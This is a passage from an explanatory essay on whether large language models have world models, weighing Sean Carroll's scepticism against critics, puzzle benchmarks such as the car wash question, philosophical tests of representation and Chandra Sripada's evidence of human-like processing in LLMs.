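The car wash experiments suggest an alternative to Carroll's view that wrong answers are evidence the model doesn't know what the words mean. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials when given only a short set of instructions for structured reasoning, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the same instructions inside one longer prompt, it answered "drive" in none of 20 trials. The weights were the same in both cases, so a missing fact can't explain the failures.

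*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 1,145 new trick questions. Each asks for a plan that cannot work, such as using a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, and includes numbers that can prompt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to make the plan 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that had fooled a strong model.

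GLM-5.1 often failed by pointing out that the requested plan was impossible and then supplying it anyway. Wu and colleagues found that models could often state the underlying fact when asked about it without the distracting task. They infer that the task suppresses knowledge the model has. But they ran this check on cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so it is weaker evidence about the many cases where the model noticed nothing.

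These results suggest that whatever model of the situation an LLM has doesn't reliably control its answer, which fits the distinction between competence and performance. This is still a shortcoming, because a person who knows that the car is at home will normally act on that knowledge.

### Does the kind of mistake matter?

Carroll could accept most of this and still maintain that some mistakes are nearly impossible for a system with a world model, such as GPT-4's naming Aristotle as a philosopher whose name begins with M. In 2026 he told Sripada that he had also been struck by LLMs' failure to count the Rs in "strawberry".

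Sripada replied that tokens are to an LLM roughly what sensations are to a person, and that LLMs rarely work with individual letters, so he was not surprised that they miscount them. He also did not consider handling letters a core principle of human thought. His reply is a good one because a network that receives "strawberry" as one or two tokens has to learn the spelling indirectly, from texts that mention it. Someone who knew English only by ear would have similar trouble counting the Rs but could still know what a strawberry is.

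The reply works less well for Aristotle. Alphabetical lists and indexes are common in the kind of text LLMs learn from, so GPT-4 had plenty of opportunity to learn that his name starts with A. But even if it had no usable model of spelling, that would be weak evidence about its models of other things.

Carroll pointed out that the token explanation doesn't cover the car wash puzzle, which doesn't involve letters. Sripada, who had not heard the puzzle before, admitted, "I was about to say, 'You should walk.'" Carroll joked that Sripada had been spending too much time with LLMs, but agreed that their failings might sometimes resemble ours.

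Sripada isn't unusual. Wunderlich had the same question put to 10,000 people, and 28.5% chose walking. Suppose a word-associating system always says "walk", and a system with a world model says it as often as these people did. A single "walk" then multiplies the odds in favour of word association by 1/0.285, or about 3.5. That is some evidence, but Carroll's argument requires that a system with a world model would almost never say "walk".

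Carroll had met this objection in 2023, when people told him that they would have got the skillet question wrong too. He answered that this didn't excuse GPT, because it doesn't make silly mistakes out of laziness. Even if he is right, people who make such mistakes have world models, so the mistakes alone can't show that GPT lacks one. In the same episode, Carroll suggested that people mostly run "on autopilot" and use their full abilities only in special circumstances. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a chatbot that rambled about which way to rotate a board game, and likens its output to that of "well-read humans writing on autopilot".

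Some mistakes fit Carroll's argument better. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. A person in a hurry might also suggest walking, but would be unlikely to then suggest driving a car that was still at home. The model seems to have lost track of where the car was. Carroll is right that the kind of mistake matters, but mistakes on the strawberry and first-letter questions are not the kind that supports his argument.

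### Anything truly new?

Carroll also predicted in 2023 that an LLM asked about dark matter or the cosmological constant would repeat what people have already said and "not come up with anything truly new along those lines", because it learned from human text. Later in the episode he was less sure, and allowed that LLMs might become good at cutting-edge research.

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that human mathematicians could not. Nobody had written those solutions down, so learning from human text evidently doesn't limit a system to what people have already said. Carroll could fairly reply that he was talking about theories in physics, and about LLMs that only look for patterns in existing text. He had left room for different or hybrid approaches, and developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions.

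A system can produce something new without a model of the physical world. Because a computer can check a formal proof, a system can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. AlphaGo, an older example, beat the best human players at Go without representing anything beyond the board. Carroll described it as merely going through a billion combinations, but a listener pointed out that it combined search with a network that had learned from expert games.

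Still, search alone is unlikely to explain a long and original proof, because there are too many possible steps to try blindly. The system has to pick promising ones, which requires some grasp of how the mathematical objects constrain one another. This is close to what Carroll meant in 2024 by a toy whose parts interact, though the parts here are numbers and functions rather than physical objects. His remark that GPT-4 had no idea what a prime number is would be very hard to defend if he made it about these systems.

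## How did critics answer Carroll, and what did he concede?

Fernando del Cueto, the listener who wrote to Mindscape in February 2024 after a year of heavy LLM use, argued that LLMs excel at language by compressing a vast amount of human knowledge, with some loss, and that they must be modelling reality in some way to do this. He wrote that language overlaps with what people think, which in turn overlaps with the physical world.

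Prediction and compression are closely linked. A system that gives every possible next token a probability can store a text in about

L = −Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

bits, where tᵢ is the i-th token. A token with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes up one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes up three. Training an LLM to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text, which is possible only because text has regularities. Many of these come from the world. People rarely write about needing oven gloves to hold ice cream, because ice cream is cold.

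A good LLM therefore probably captures many facts about the world, but it may not organize them into a model. A network can predict planetary orbits almost perfectly without having learned Newton's law.

Carroll replied that del Cueto had only played with LLMs a lot and felt differently, which was "not really evidence". That is a fair response to del Cueto's impression of LLMs, but not to the argument about compression, which Carroll didn't discuss. He stood by his definition of a model but called it "absolutely possible" that LLMs had developed one implicitly.

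Carroll then brought up GPT-4's answer that it had no model of the world, which he thought might be false but "should make us think". By his own reasoning about human-sounding answers, this is weak evidence. Many people had written that LLMs merely predict words, so GPT-4 would probably have given the same answer whether or not it had a world model. A system can also have a representation without being able to report it, just as people recognize faces without being able to say how their brains do it.

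### Listeners and forum users

Other listeners replied in the comments under Carroll's *AI Thinks Different* (2023). Several agreed with him that LLMs understand nothing. One who disagreed described how an LLM might come to model the world. An LLM represents words as points in a high-dimensional space, where related concepts lie close together. Because it learns many languages, it may also pick up structure that they share. If that structure reflects how the world is arranged, the LLM has acquired a partial model of the world. The listener called such a model "passive", because the system would not actively explore it, and thought it would fall far short of a person's.

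Under this proposal, LLMs do model the world, though not as people do. But an arrangement of related concepts is more like a map than the toy with interacting parts that Carroll described in 2024. To answer the skillet question correctly, the system would still have to work out what happens to a hot pan overnight.

Another listener complained that Carroll hadn't said what a model of the world is. To the listener, he sometimes seemed to mean something only physicists with PhDs have, and at other times the ability to picture a chessboard. The listener thought a developmental psychologist would apply a less strict standard to a child, and asked whether Carroll recognized any intermediate levels. Carroll defined the term in his answer to del Cueto but didn't describe any such levels.

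A comment about a colleague with aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, gives some support to the worry about picturing things. The colleague does well academically and says she thinks in terms of meanings. She presumably has a world model, and if she does, a system can have one without being able to visualize anything.

A listener who signed as Alex challenged Carroll's main reason for doubt, that nobody trained LLMs to model the world. Alex pointed out that evolution didn't prepare people to understand black holes or dark energy either, yet people study them with abilities that evolved because they aided survival. Alex asked why training on text couldn't have a similar side effect. The comparison is good but not exact, because physicists extended an ability to model everyday things that evolution had favoured directly, whereas an LLM would have to acquire its first world model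 as a side effect.

On an internet forum, someone retold the skillet example and said the LLM answered wrongly because it chose the best match for a next phrase. A commenter objected that LLMs use "a learned model of concepts in the world" to decide whether an answer should begin with yes or no, and that they can solve unfamiliar problems this way. The commenter added that LLMs are "only book-learned" and so rather stupid about frying pans and ovens. This would explain why they get some unfamiliar questions right and some simple ones wrong, though the commenter had no evidence about what happens inside the network. Another user granted that an LLM has never felt a burn, but pointed out that a person born numb hasn't either and can still learn that hot pans are dangerous, so a system doesn't need the sensation to have a model of a hot pan.

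### Tests of representation

The dispute over definitions raises an older philosophical question about what makes an internal state represent something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein apply several philosophical tests for representation to LLMs. They address the wider question of whether LLMs have beliefs and desires, and are not replying to Carroll.

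Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LLMs meet key conditions of four kinds of theory about what makes an internal state represent something. On informational theories, a state represents a thing by carrying information about it. On causal theories, representation depends on how the state is connected to causes and effects. Structural theories require the relations among internal states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Teleosemantic theories require the state to have the function of tracking the thing, which can come from evolution or learning. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether LLMs also have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require.

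The teleosemantic test matters most for Carroll's argument. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals survive, although nobody designed hearts to do it. Training likewise favours weights that improve prediction. If a pattern of activations tracks how hot a pan is, and training produced the pattern because tracking heat improved predictions, then its function is to represent heat, even if no programmer asked for that. Carroll is right that this might never have happened in an actual LLM, but the fact that no programmer asked for it is a weak reason to think it hasn't.

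### Carroll's position in 2025

A year after del Cueto's question, a listener called Ptmilo asked whether Carroll's objection rested on intuition or on a principle, perhaps from information theory. Carroll answered in the February 2025 question episode of Mindscape that he had no proof. He was open to the possibility that LLMs had in effect invented intelligence, a model of the world and counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would happen if things were different), and said evidence of this would be "super duper interesting". But he saw no reason to expect it, and said that "in the data, I see no evidence of that happening". He said LLMs were clearly getting better, but failed in just the ways one would expect of systems that don't map the causes of things.

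By then Carroll knew of the Othello experiments, which he had discussed with Lex Fridman ten months earlier. His statement that he saw no evidence is defensible only if he meant evidence about causal and counterfactual reasoning in LLMs trained on ordinary text. His view would then be close to Melanie Mitchell's, except that she credited LLMs with something like maps. Carroll had grouped world models with human intelligence and counterfactual reasoning, so his account didn't allow for a system that has a map but lacks the other two.

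### Sripada's case

Chandra Sripada is a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan who studies both people and LLMs. This mattered to Carroll, who had never given much weight to what AI industry leaders said about thinking, because their expertise is in computers. When Carroll interviewed Sripada in August 2026, he said that LLMs might have rediscovered the mechanisms of human thought, or they might be a kind of alien intelligence that has found another way to sound human.

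Carroll first suggested that LLMs differ from him because he outlines a book before writing it, whereas they produce one token at a time. Sripada replied that a system can write token by token and still plan ahead. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model the first line of a rhyme, about seeing a carrot and having to grab it. Looking inside the network, they found that it had selected "rabbit" to end the next line before writing the words leading up to it.

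Sripada thought tallying LLMs' odd mistakes, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", would never settle the matter. He preferred to look for effects psychologists had already documented in people, and then for the mechanisms behind them. Readers stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they take "raced" as the main verb and then have no place for "fell". People who memorize a list recall its beginning and end better than its middle. Sripada said LLMs show both effects. Models that process images are also worse at picking out an object by a combination of features than by a single one, as people are.

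His favourite example was the distinction between fast and slow thinking. Fast thinking is automatic, as when one recognizes a famous face. Slow thinking takes effort, as in multiplying large numbers in one's head, but can handle new problems. An LLM can produce some facts, such as which sport Michael Jordan played, almost directly from its weights, which Sripada compares to fast thinking. Other tasks require it to build something up in its activations. Given "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, Marie Curie is", it has to infer that the task is to name nationalities. Sripada described this as roughly Bayesian:

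P(task | examples) ∝ P(examples | task) × P(task)

The network probably doesn't calculate these terms one by one. He thinks training has given it a shortcut to much the same answer, and that it can use this shortcut on new tasks even though its weights no longer change. It can also reason in writing. For example, suppose a model is asked how many sisters Martin has if his sister Julia has two. A model that answers immediately is likely to say two, but one that writes out the steps first can notice that Julia is also his sister.

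Sripada's laboratory tested the comparison with a version of the Stroop task. In the usual task, people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word's meaning, which is hard when "red" is printed in blue. The researchers used Gemma 2B, a small model not trained to follow instructions. It habitually continues "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is" with "red". They put a rule before the sentence that swaps red and blue, and traced the network's pathways for the habit and for the rule. When they made the rule very long, the model followed it less well, but only when the rule conflicted with the habit. Sripada said that a long rule would cause people the same difficulty.

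Part of this resemblance may be cheap, because many systems that combine a habit with a rule would behave similarly. Suppose that the rule contributes *r* to the log odds of a right answer, and that the habit adds *a* when it agrees with the rule and subtracts *a* when it conflicts:

log odds = r + a (agreement)

log odds = r − a (conflict)

With *r* = 3 and *a* = 2, the system is right 99% of the time when rule and habit agree and 73% when they conflict. If a longer rule reduces *r* to 1.5, these figures fall to 97% and 38%, so nearly all the loss of accuracy is in the conflicting cases. The sum isn't specific to people. But Sripada's group also found an effect that the sum doesn't predict. In people, a conflict usually does less harm when it comes right after another one, and Gemma showed this pattern too.

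### Why would prediction lead to human-like thinking?

Sripada once believed that evolution had built fast and slow thinking into the brain. Finding both in a small model trained only on prediction convinced him that such training can produce them. This answers Carroll's earlier complaint that he saw no reason why training should lead to anything of the kind, but it doesn't explain why it does.

Sripada's explanation starts from an argument by Rosa Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience, and Dan Yamins, a computational neuroscientist. An easy problem has many solutions, so a monkey, a person and a neural network may each have their own way of sorting pictures into ten kinds. Few methods work for a million kinds, so different systems are more likely to arrive at the same one. If this is right, more capable models should resemble the brain more closely. Researchers check this by giving the same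 material to a model and to people in a scanner, then testing how well the model's activations predict the people's brain activity. Sripada said the results are mixed but mostly favourable.

The design of the network narrows the options further. In a transformer, each layer makes a small change to a running state instead of rewriting it:

new state = old state + change(old state)

This resembles an influential theory in cognitive science that the mind keeps a central state in memory and applies many if–then rules to it, such as "if the kettle is empty, fill it". Carroll took this as another strategy that LLMs had reinvented, but Sripada pointed out that engineers had built the running state into the network. So the resemblance is interesting, but it isn't evidence that prediction alone leads to human-like thinking.

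Sripada called the explanation speculative. One weakness is that two systems facing different hard problems may well find different solutions, and people don't learn about frying pans by predicting text from the internet. Sripada answers that people are constantly predicting too. In a 1980 experiment, readers' brain activity changed sharply within a few hundred milliseconds when a sentence about spreading something on warm bread ended in "socks". But people also predict what they will see and feel, so their problem differs from an LLM's.

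The amount of data LLMs need is a more serious difficulty. Sripada estimated that a child needs about 100 million tokens to become fluent, and an LLM 100 to 300 billion, or 1,000 to 3,000 times as many. He called this "an embarrassment for my position". In his defence, he distinguished how a mind acquires its contents from how those contents end up organized. An LLM might learn much less efficiently than a child and still reach a similar result. He also suggested that a few small design changes could close the gap, since one small change, adding the running state, had made very deep networks trainable. Until someone finds such changes, it is reasonable to suspect that children start out with something LLMs lack, or learn a great deal from sources other than words.

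### How far did Carroll move?

Carroll found all this "very persuasive". In his introduction to the episode, he said Sripada had made a really good case that LLMs think as people do "at least in an important set of ways", and that the conversation had shifted his credences "in important ways". He didn't say by how much, and added that new evidence could shift them back. Sripada said nothing he had told Carroll settled the argument, and that he had deliberately favoured one side because listeners were probably more familiar with the other.

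Carroll did not concede that LLMs are conscious or responsible moral agents. Sripada argued that if the internal states of LLMs work like those of people, LLMs may deserve moral consideration on several theories of ethics and may be conscious on some theories of consciousness. Carroll countered that consciousness may depend on metabolism and other bodily processes as well as on information, a view he associates with the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Sripada admitted he didn't know what to think about this.

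Carroll also did not say whether he still believed that LLMs lack world models. He has not devoted another episode of Mindscape to the subject. Between the Sripada interview and 23 November 2026, he released twelve more interviews, on topics from black holes to forensic pathology, and three episodes of listeners' questions.

A system can have human-like processing without a world model, or the reverse. Gemma could pass the crayon test by learning to swap two words, without representing colour. Othello-GPT represents the board, but nobody has shown that it chooses moves as a person does. Mitchell can therefore consistently credit LLMs with something like maps and argue, as on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* in August 2026, that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms.

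Most of Sripada's evidence concerned how LLMs process information. His examples of what researchers look for with probes and interventions were grammatical number and clause boundaries, which are features of language. His closest parallel to Carroll's skillet example was that LLMs "just know" that a dropped vase will shatter. A system could know that from having read it many times, but Carroll originally asked whether it could also work out what happens when someone drops the vase onto cushions.
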